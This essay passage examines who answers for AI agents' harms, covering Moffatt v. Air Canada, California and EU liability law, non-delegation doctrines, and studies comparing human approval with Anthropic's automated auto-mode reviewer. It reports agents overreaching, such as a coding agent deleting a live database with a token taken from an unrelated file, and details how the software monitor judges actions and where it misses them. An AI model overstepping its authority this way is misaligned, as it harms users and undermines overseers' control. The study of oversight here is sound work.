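Neither the United States nor the European Union yet has a general rule making principals strictly liable for everything their AI agents do. The main changes so far have made it harder to blame the machine or increased its manufacturer's liability.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability for an agent typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. Air Canada made a more unusual argument in a dispute over its website's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, which was explained on another page of the website, didn't allow applications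 after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

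The case gives only limited support to the claim that companies answer for their AI, though people often cite it as proof. It is a small-claims decision from British Columbia that other courts don't have to follow. The tribunal also found the airline negligent, so it didn't need to decide whether a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would be liable too. And the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might have issued the refund.

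California has since banned a version of Air Canada's argument. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law doesn't impose strict liability, and a principal who shows that nobody could have foreseen the harm may still win.

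The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, mainly on manufacturers. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so the manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A company that only uses an agent is generally outside the directive, although one that substantially modifies the agent may count as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

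California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test how far foreseeability extends. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had both developed the agents and set them to work. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and is therefore a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

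Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. On this argument, the state has to show only that weak safeguards made something like this break-in likely, not that anyone predicted this particular one. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help OpenAI show it was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes it harder to claim that nobody foresaw the danger. The suit is less than three weeks old, and the state's claims are still allegations.

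### The employee behind the company

A natural objection is that all this concerns organisations rather than individual overseers. If Air Canada pays Moffatt, we still don't know whether anyone at the airline approved the chatbot's answers, or should have. A large company might treat the damages as a cost of doing business while its staff go on approving whatever their agents propose, in which case its liability would make no human overseer more responsible.

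Defenders of liability reply that the company will pass the pressure on to its employees. A company that has to pay for deleted files will want to know who gave the agent access to them. It can write rules about scope, train its approvers and discipline those who ignore the rules. It also knows more than a court does about how many requests an approver had to handle that day and how much time she had.

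Victims can often sue a careless employee as well as the company, though the company usually has more money. Whether the employee ends up paying depends largely on indemnity, a promise or duty to cover someone else's loss. An earlier version of *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* notes that principals have a duty to indemnify agents who act within their authority. This duty protects an engineer who follows the rules, which gives her a reason to follow them. A company can also ask the supplier of its AI agent for an indemnity, but it may not have one when something goes wrong. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis with senior executives and found that the mock company's supplier contracts didn't specify who was responsible for an agent's errors. Everyone had also assumed that someone was responsible for oversight, but nobody had assigned the job.

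Insurance makes it more likely that victims get paid, even when the liable company is small. Insurers can also influence scope by charging less for an agent with a spending cap or refusing to cover one that can delete backups. But a company whose insurer pays for every loss has less reason to be careful, so the policy should make the company pay part of the loss.

Some plaintiffs name individuals. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a complaint over ChatGPT that includes negligence and strict liability claims. That suit targets the chief executive, but a company's internal discipline can easily fall on someone much more junior. A company that has just paid damages has a motive to blame the employee who clicked "approve", whether or not she deserves it. Liability under the private-law view compensates the victim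 and gives the company an incentive to take care, but it offers the employee little protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

### Who pays for the archive

If the agent permanently deletes the finance department's archive, the company bears the loss because it owned the archive. The company pays for reconstructing the records and any penalty for failing to produce them. It might recover something from the agent's supplier, if the contract allows it. The EU directive wouldn't help, since these are business data. The engineer probably pays nothing, though her manager may reprimand her.

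Suppose the archive also held the only copy of a customer's records. Under strict liability, the company has to compensate the customer. Under negligence, it would point to the restricted account, the 500-gigabyte cap and the ninety-day bin, and the customer would ask why nobody checked with finance before the bin emptied. If the engineer was careless, the company is liable for that too, because she was doing her job. If she broke a company rule by letting the agent use her administrator account, the company could discipline her, but it would probably still owe the customer the money.

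## The case for powers that may not be delegated

If an agent destroys a customer's records, the company can pay for them. Money does less for someone who spends a week in custody because software misread his file. Even if he is compensated, he will want to know who decided to lock him up, and it isn't good enough to tell him that nobody in particular did, even if the software is usually right. On this view, some decisions must stay with a person, however capable the agent is and however reliably it stays within its limits.

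Public law has long dealt with this problem, because officials exercise powers that belong to someone else. Courts rarely forbid delegation outright, since no government could work without it. They mostly ask whether the delegator has kept real control.

### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. Congress can still leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", a test that dates from 1928. The statute must make clear what policy the agency has to pursue and where the agency's authority ends. The test is lenient, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes.

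The Court restated the test in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges phone companies a levy to subsidise services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. In early 2022 the levy was 25.2% of the companies' projected revenue. The challengers objected that Congress had set no cap or fixed rate. The Court held, six to three, that it didn't need to. Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as a maximum as well as a minimum, and had specified whom to help and with what kinds of service. The majority added that a statute could contain a number and still leave an agency with boundless power. The engineer's 500-gigabyte cap has the same weakness, but the statement of purpose in her mission order is closer to an intelligible principle.

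The challengers also objected that a private company prepares the forecasts behind the levy and that the FCC rubber-stamps them. The Court replied that the forecasts can't take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". If the FCC rarely changes the forecasts, that is as hard to interpret as an approver's low override rate. The Court noted that the FCC might have settled differences informally beforehand, or the company's task might be so narrow that there is little to dispute.

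This may be a sensible rule for deciding whether a levy is valid, but it sets too low a standard for responsibility. Someone who approves everything without reading it keeps the formal authority to refuse, but knows almost nothing about what she has allowed.

### Subordinates and outsiders

Who receives the power also matters. The 1996 Telecommunications Act required the FCC to determine which parts of their networks the established phone companies had to share with new competitors. For the switches that serve homes and small businesses, the FCC found that competitors needed access nationwide, but let state regulators decide otherwise for particular markets, which they had almost unlimited freedom to define. A company could ask the FCC to review a state's decision, but the FCC didn't promise to respond.

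In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the commission had acted unlawfully by passing decisions to outsiders without clear permission from Congress. An agency may pass decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress intended otherwise, because the agency clearly remains responsible for them. When outsiders decide, it is less clear who is accountable, and they may pursue goals of their own.

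Stephenson (2021) explains in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that the ruling still allows an agency to make an outsider's consent a condition of its own approval, rely on outsiders to gather facts, or ask them for advice, as long as it makes the final decision itself. Stephenson, then a clerk to the judge who wrote the opinion, also quotes its warning that an agency may not "rubber stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice. This warning sounds stricter than the Supreme Court's later language.

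An AI agent resembles a subordinate in some ways and an outsider in others. A government office that runs one is as clearly responsible for it as for a junior clerk. But a supplier trained the agent, and it may not share the office's aims, which was the court's worry about outsiders. The cautious solution is to let the agent gather facts and make recommendations but leave the decision to an official.

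### British ministers and European agencies

British law reaches a similar result by holding the minister responsible. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company complained that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory in wartime. The Court of Appeal held that ministers normally act through their officials and that an official's decision legally counts as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

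The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order to detain him without trial. The court held that the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally, partly because the power was so serious. (Parliament passed a law in 2023 to undo the ruling.)

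It is doubtful whether software can be an "official" in this sense. Parliament avoided the question for welfare benefits with the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make certain decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

The EU's Meroni doctrine strictly limits the discretion that institutions may delegate. It comes from a 1958 case in which the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had let private bodies run a scrap metal subsidy scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the amount it had to pay. The Court of Justice held that an institution can't delegate powers it doesn't have, and that it may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria. The court reasoned that wide discretion would replace the delegator's choices with the delegate's and so bring about "an actual transfer of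 responsibility". It relaxed the doctrine a little in 2014, when it allowed the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling in emergencies because the law set out detailed conditions for a ban.

### A decision that nobody made

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an official typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that the official didn't read before it went out. The letter said the office would accept 839,115.43 dollars, interest included, if Pintarich paid by 30 January. He borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him he still owed most of the interest.

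In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges of the Federal Court of Australia sided with the tax office. They agreed that Pintarich had read the letter in the natural way, but held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it, and the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that an authority shouldn't be able to disown a letter because its official had meant something else. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, also calls for a more flexible definition of a decision. Pintarich failed to get the case heard by Australia's highest court. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, an article from Legalwise Seminars, warns that the tax office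 could now make the same argument about other automated letters.

The software was only a letter template, but the ruling also matters for AI agents. The majority's rule requires a person to make the decision, yet here it let the office benefit from not reading its own letter, at the expense of the man who relied on it. Air Canada, by contrast, lost when it tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot's advice. A duty to decide personally seems to need a second rule, that an authority may not benefit from neglecting that duty.

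| Rule | What a valid delegation depends on | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | The delegator has set the policy and the boundaries | A stated purpose and firm limits |
| US rule on outsiders | The agency keeps the final decision, unless Congress allows otherwise | The agent recommends and a person decides |
| Carltona | The official is competent and a minister answers for the choice | A named person answers for using the agent |
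| Meroni | The task is well defined and the delegator can check it | No broad goals such as "cut costs" |
| Pintarich | Someone with authority has reached a conclusion | An approver has considered the matter |

The rules differ most on discretion. American law lets an institution delegate wide discretion if the purpose is clear, while the Meroni doctrine requires the institution to keep it.

### What nurses and lawyers may hand over

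Professional rules apply similar ideas to individuals. American nursing guidelines list five "rights" of delegation: the right task, under the right circumstances, to the right person, with the right directions and communication, and with the right supervision and evaluation. A nurse might ask an assistant to measure a stable patient's blood pressure every hour and report any reading below a certain figure. If the patient becomes unstable, the circumstances are no longer right, even though the task and the assistant are the same. The nurse may not delegate clinical judgement, so she must interpret any low reading herself. She stays accountable for the patient, while the assistant is responsible for measuring correctly.

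Model Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association (ABA), which most states have adopted in some form, covers lawyers who get help from nonlawyers. A supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the helper's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's duties. She is responsible for the helper's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly accepted it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, and in 2024 it advised lawyers to apply the rule to generative AI.

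Under both sets of rules, the delegator is at fault if she delegated the wrong task, chose the wrong delegate or supervised badly, even if she didn't see the harmful act. She does not have to answer for every accident. These rules suit AI agents well, except that they depend on a delegator who understands the work, which vibe coders may not, and a delegate who can share responsibility, which an agent can't.

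### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for restricting the people who build agents as well as those who use them. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's execution the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | In the storage case |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Summarises a list of files |
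| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Marks each file "keep" or "review" |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | Chooses a file and calls the "move" tool |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Clears the storage overnight with the tools it has |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own clean-up program and runs it |

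The researchers reviewed studies and product descriptions to assess how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. They conclude that the risks grow as users give up control, partly because errors build up over many steps. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block its contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find ways around such barriers. The researchers also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

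Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help us understand human intelligence and correct for human error. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a general intelligence should remain under some human control. This fits Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and capability, since a very capable model need not be fully autonomous.

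The definition of the top level is harder to defend. If it covers every agent that writes and runs new code, it includes the coding agents that programmers now use every day. Elsewhere the paper limits full autonomy to agents that do this "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent in a sandbox would be acceptable, and the proposal would come close to what security engineers already want.

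The levels also leave out how much of its environment an agent can affect. The PocketOS agent needed only one command to delete the database, while an agent that writes its own programs in a sealed sandbox can do little harm outside it. The researchers themselves say that some benefits, such as efficiency, can also grow with autonomy. Their finding that full autonomy has no clear benefit therefore needs more support than a review of this kind can give.

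### What people want to keep for themselves

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person judged nine everyday tasks, drawn at random from a set of 45, with one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

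Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51, followed by creative work (1.93) and medicine (1.95). For mental health tasks, 32% of the answers were "none", compared with 10% for travel. But another 10% of the mental health answers were "the entire amount", so there was no area that everyone wanted to keep for themselves.

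Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with about 0.47 points more automation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. How much a task affected the well-being of people they cared about made no measurable difference after the researchers accounted for other factors. The study is therefore of limited use in setting a rule about responsibility, because a rule based on people's preferences about their own affairs may not protect anyone else.

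Wheeler and colleagues also asked those who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66% were requests for help or collaboration, 48% were requests for the AI to do the task itself, and 26% were both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work and a person makes the final decision. However, only 8.8% of the answers included an explicit request for review, approval or a similar form of control. Some people may have taken that for granted, but the evidence for this part of the conclusion is fairly weak. The tasks were also hypothetical, and 88% of the participants considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

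### Is there a test that doesn't need a list?

If preferences differ this much, a general test for what nobody may delegate would help. Three criteria seem promising: whether the decision is irreversible, coerces someone, or needs judgement. The last column below gives what are probably common intuitions about six decisions.

| Decision | Irreversible? | Coercive? | Needs judgement? | Must a person decide? |
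|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a spam folder | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
| Fining a driver whom a camera caught speeding | No | Yes | Hardly | No, if he can appeal to one |
| Choosing a name for a product | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refusing to waive a taxpayer's interest | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Withdrawing life support | Yes | Not usually | Yes | Yes |
| Detaining someone without trial | Yes, for the time lost | Yes | Yes | Yes |

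A person must make any decision that needs judgement and is also either coercive or gravely irreversible. This combination of criteria works better than any one of them alone. If irreversibility were the only test, an agent could not send an email. Coercion explains much of the unease about autonomous weapons, but as the only test it would rule out speed cameras and fail to cover decisions about life support. Forbidding agents to make any decision that needs judgement would rule out most of what makes them useful.

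The weak point in this case is the term "judgement". If it means whatever machines do badly, fewer decisions will be reserved for people as models improve. A more stable definition is that a decision needs judgement when the rules leave it open, so that somebody has to choose and give reasons to the person affected. German administrative law uses a similar idea. An authority may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion.

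This test still requires lists. Someone has to define how grave a decision must be to be reserved, and sort decisions in advance, as Dayos did with its forbidden tier, because an agent may not recognise a reserved decision.

Reserving decisions for people also has a drawback, because people can be slow and inconsistent. The Federal Court of Australia's *iDecide*, a judge's speech on migration law, expresses optimism that, with proper safeguards, automation can make official decisions more consistent, accurate and timely. If an agent decided asylum claims more accurately than officials do, insisting on an official would harm some applicants. Defenders of reserved powers can reply that the agent may still prepare the whole case, but they have to accept that the official will sometimes overrule it wrongly.

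### Whose archive it is to delete

The first Meroni rule, that no one can delegate a power they don't have, applies to the engineer even though she isn't a public authority. Her company asked her to cut the storage bill, but that probably doesn't entitle her to decide which records finance keeps for the auditors. So neither she nor the agent may permanently delete the archive, even if someone saved it in an engineering folder. The agent may find it, look up who last edited it and recommend deletion, but someone in finance has to decide.

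Permanently deleting unfamiliar records also meets the combined test, because it needs judgement and the loss could be grave. Moving them to the bin doesn't, since anyone can move them back, so the agent can do that overnight. But after ninety days the system empties the bin, and the records are deleted without anyone having decided to delete them. In the FCC case, the Supreme Court accepted a similar deadline, under which the levy counts as approved after 14 days, but only because the FCC had already reviewed the figures before the 14 days began. The engineer should turn off automatic emptying and ask the owner of each folder to confirm what can go. If the records don't show who owns the archive, she has to open the folder and find out before anyone deletes it.

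## Do people notice dangerous actions, and should software review them instead?

If the engineer asks someone in finance what she may delete, the archive's safety depends on how carefully that person reads her message. Most of the safeguards so far have the same weakness, because at some point they rely on a person to read a request before approving it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which people rarely noticed that a request was dangerous, and the company cited the result when it handed most approvals to software.

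### The August 2026 trial

The trial used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

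Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a setting in which software reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures show how far the two overlapped:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this trial, using both human and software review would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than software review alone.

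Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the software's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue probably explains the difference between the testers. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been answering quickly from the start.

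The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they lost nothing if they approved something destructive, and they may have wanted to finish. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if agents can work longer without interruption. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the software refused in the trial, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

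A second comparison by Anthropic used real work. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a language model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. This avoids the artificial setting, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did.

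In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also points out that the software still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic separately reports that none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation of this result.

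Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that a later release made it the default on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably safe. Like a low override rate, the approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly points out that hospital staff who dismiss a computer warning may have seen a duplicate message or made a sound clinical decision, rather than been inattentive. The trial is better evidence than the approval rate because Anthropic knew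 which commands were dangerous.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they don't agree to everything. A user sees a plan, written in ordinary language, before the work starts, when she has a fresh idea of what she wants. A permission prompt interrupts her, and she has to decide on one command whose effects she may not understand.

Most rejected plans are probably unwelcome rather than dangerous. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding or a poor approach, and users are well placed to judge both. We don't know whether they would also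 spot a dangerous step in a plan, because the trial tested only prompts.

An agent can also depart from its plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that even experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. They suggest, among other remedies, letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. The engineer would get one list of forty folders instead of forty prompts, and might notice that three of the folders belong to the same project. This works only while she can still reverse the changes, so the agent should move the folders to the bin rather than permanently delete them.

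Some evidence suggests that a concrete list of changes helps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such lists were less likely to approve destructive commands, or requests to read passwords and other secrets, without a close look. But among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Knowing about past incidents didn't help either. Of the developers who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

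It therefore seems better for a person to review the plan at the start and a batch of reversible changes at the end than to review each command in between. This approach does not cover commands that can't be reversed.

### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

Hospitals have for years studied a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drugs that may interact badly. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system to send 75% fewer alerts, and acceptance improved.

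The usual explanation for these overrides is alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after seeing too many. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that researchers still understand alarm fatigue poorly and measure it inconsistently, often by inferring it from the overrides. The medical centre's experience nevertheless suggests that an organisation should prompt its staff less often before it tells them to concentrate harder.

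Automation bias can affect even someone who isn't tired. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

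People are also less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it takes extra work, according to a randomised experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Permission prompts have the same problem, because approving takes one click while refusing may mean investigating the action and delaying the work.

Some research is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did the kind of task they do at work, and many of the other participants had little reason to check anything. By this reasoning, developers working on their own code should do better than Anthropic's testers. But wrong suggestions misled the radiologists, who were also experts doing a familiar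 task.

### People supervising agents

In one of two recent experiments on people supervising AI agents, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. They spent nearly eleven minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and under six on tasks where they missed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An overseer's belief that she has checked properly is therefore weak evidence that she has.

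A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These are small numbers, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether overseers are still paying attention, and giving those who miss them a break. If attention fades as fast as it seems to have here, planting one error a month would test it but do little to maintain it.

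Human approval worked much better in the other experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial.

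The difference probably comes from the conditions. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. The participants had no time to get used to harmless requests. The engineer can also describe actions in plain language, but she can't safely make dangerous actions common enough to keep herself alert.

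In another version of Yan's experiment, a language model screened the actions first and referred doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and people approved 46% of them. Some may have wanted the insurance, which would make their approval a valid decision. But if a company wants certain actions never to happen, software that only refers them to a person is a poor safeguard.

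In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher.

### How a software reviewer decides

Software doesn't get bored of reviewing requests, as people do. It can also check actions for the many users who switch off permission prompts and would otherwise have no check at all. In the March 2026 version described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, simple rules let through harmless actions, such as reading a file. For riskier actions, a language model separate from the agent decided whether to block them before they ran, based on what the action would really do and whether the user had authorised it.

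Anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a programmer says "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project), that doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Users and organisations can add rules about which systems to trust and what to block.

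When the software blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands over to the user. It is meant to block, for example, an agent that starts searching files for other access tokens after a login error. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file after a similar problem, though nobody knows whether auto mode would have blocked it.

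Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The software wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% (about nine) of the overreaching ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent.

These rates depend partly on how cautious Anthropic wanted the software to be. A quick first filter missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks the actions the filter flags, which removes most false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through. Anthropic was therefore trading some of its users' safety for convenience. That may have been reasonable, because users who face constant false alarms tend to switch the checks off, but most users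 had no say in the choice.

Vague requests are harder for the software to review. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in early 2026 on tasks that deliberately left the exact target, scope or risk open. It missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was so different, and Anthropic has since strengthened the software. But a reviewer that checks actions against the user's words has little to check against if she wrote only "cut costs", so automatic review is a weak reason to delegate a broad task.

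Showing the reviewer what an action would do also helps. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in a sandbox, records the effects, and only then decides whether to keep them. Of 682 test tasks, 19.7% ended in harm when there was no approval step. Reviewers that judged only the text they were given reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and the new system reduced it to 6.7%. A second test used pairs of tasks that differed only in whether a hidden part of the program was harmful. The system wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless tasks, while the same model without the report on effects blocked 62%.

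The sandbox adds about half a second to each command the system allows. It can't undo an email or a bank transfer, so these must not leave the sandbox during the trial run. An engineer who has to approve a deletion would probably also benefit from a report like this.

### A year of prompts

Suppose the engineer's agents make 200 requests a day and one in every 1,000 is dangerous. This rate is an assumption. Over 250 working days she would face 50,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous. The studies give very different estimates of how many would get through:

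| Reviewer | Source of the miss rate | Share missed | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Anthropic's trial, all testers | 86.4% | 43 |
| Person | Anthropic's trial, after 50 prompts | about 95% | 47 or 48 |
| Person | Yan's short session | 40.4% | 20 |
| Software | Anthropic's trial | 11% | 5 or 6 |
| Software | Anthropic's 52 real actions | 17% | 8 or 9 |
| Software | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 81% | 40 or 41 |

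The fairest comparison is between the 43 and the 5 or 6, because people and software judged the same commands. If dangerous commands are rarer, both numbers shrink in proportion, assuming that people's attention doesn't change. The last row is a warning about vague tasks, but it doesn't show that people would do better, because Anthropic's testers didn't get those tasks.

False alarms would cause little trouble. If the software wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless requests, that would be about 200 a year, or less than one per working day. Most of its blocks would be mistakes, since it would stop only about 45 dangerous actions, but the agent would usually need just one more attempt after each mistaken block.

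Even if the software stops 45 dangerous actions a year, the five or six it misses may still be too many, because one of them could destroy the live database and its backups. Automatic review makes disasters rarer but doesn't limit the damage they do, so the engineer still needs a restricted account and backups that the agent can't reach.

### Did anyone decide?

When software that reviews an agent's actions lets a dangerous one through, the user doesn't know about it and has no chance to refuse. Anyone who bases responsibility on approval will say that no person decided to allow it. If the user is prompted instead, the action goes ahead only after a person has at least approved it.

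Defenders of automatic review can reply that the user chose the reviewer and its rules, and is responsible for them just as she is for the permissions she sets. The objection also overstates the value of manual approval. In the trial, 910 people had the dangerous command on their screens and approved it. Each could have refused, but many probably knew little more about the command than they would have if software had handled it.

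The reply is convincing for an engineer who has compared the options, read the rules, added her own and looks at what the software blocks. It is much weaker for someone who installed the product in September and never opened the settings, because Anthropic made the choices for that person. It chose the reviewer, more than twenty kinds of action to block, and the balance between missing dangerous actions and raising false alarms.

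Even people who could set their own rules often postponed the decision. In the third version of Yan's experiment, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted about overreaching actions, they approved two thirds of them. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions.

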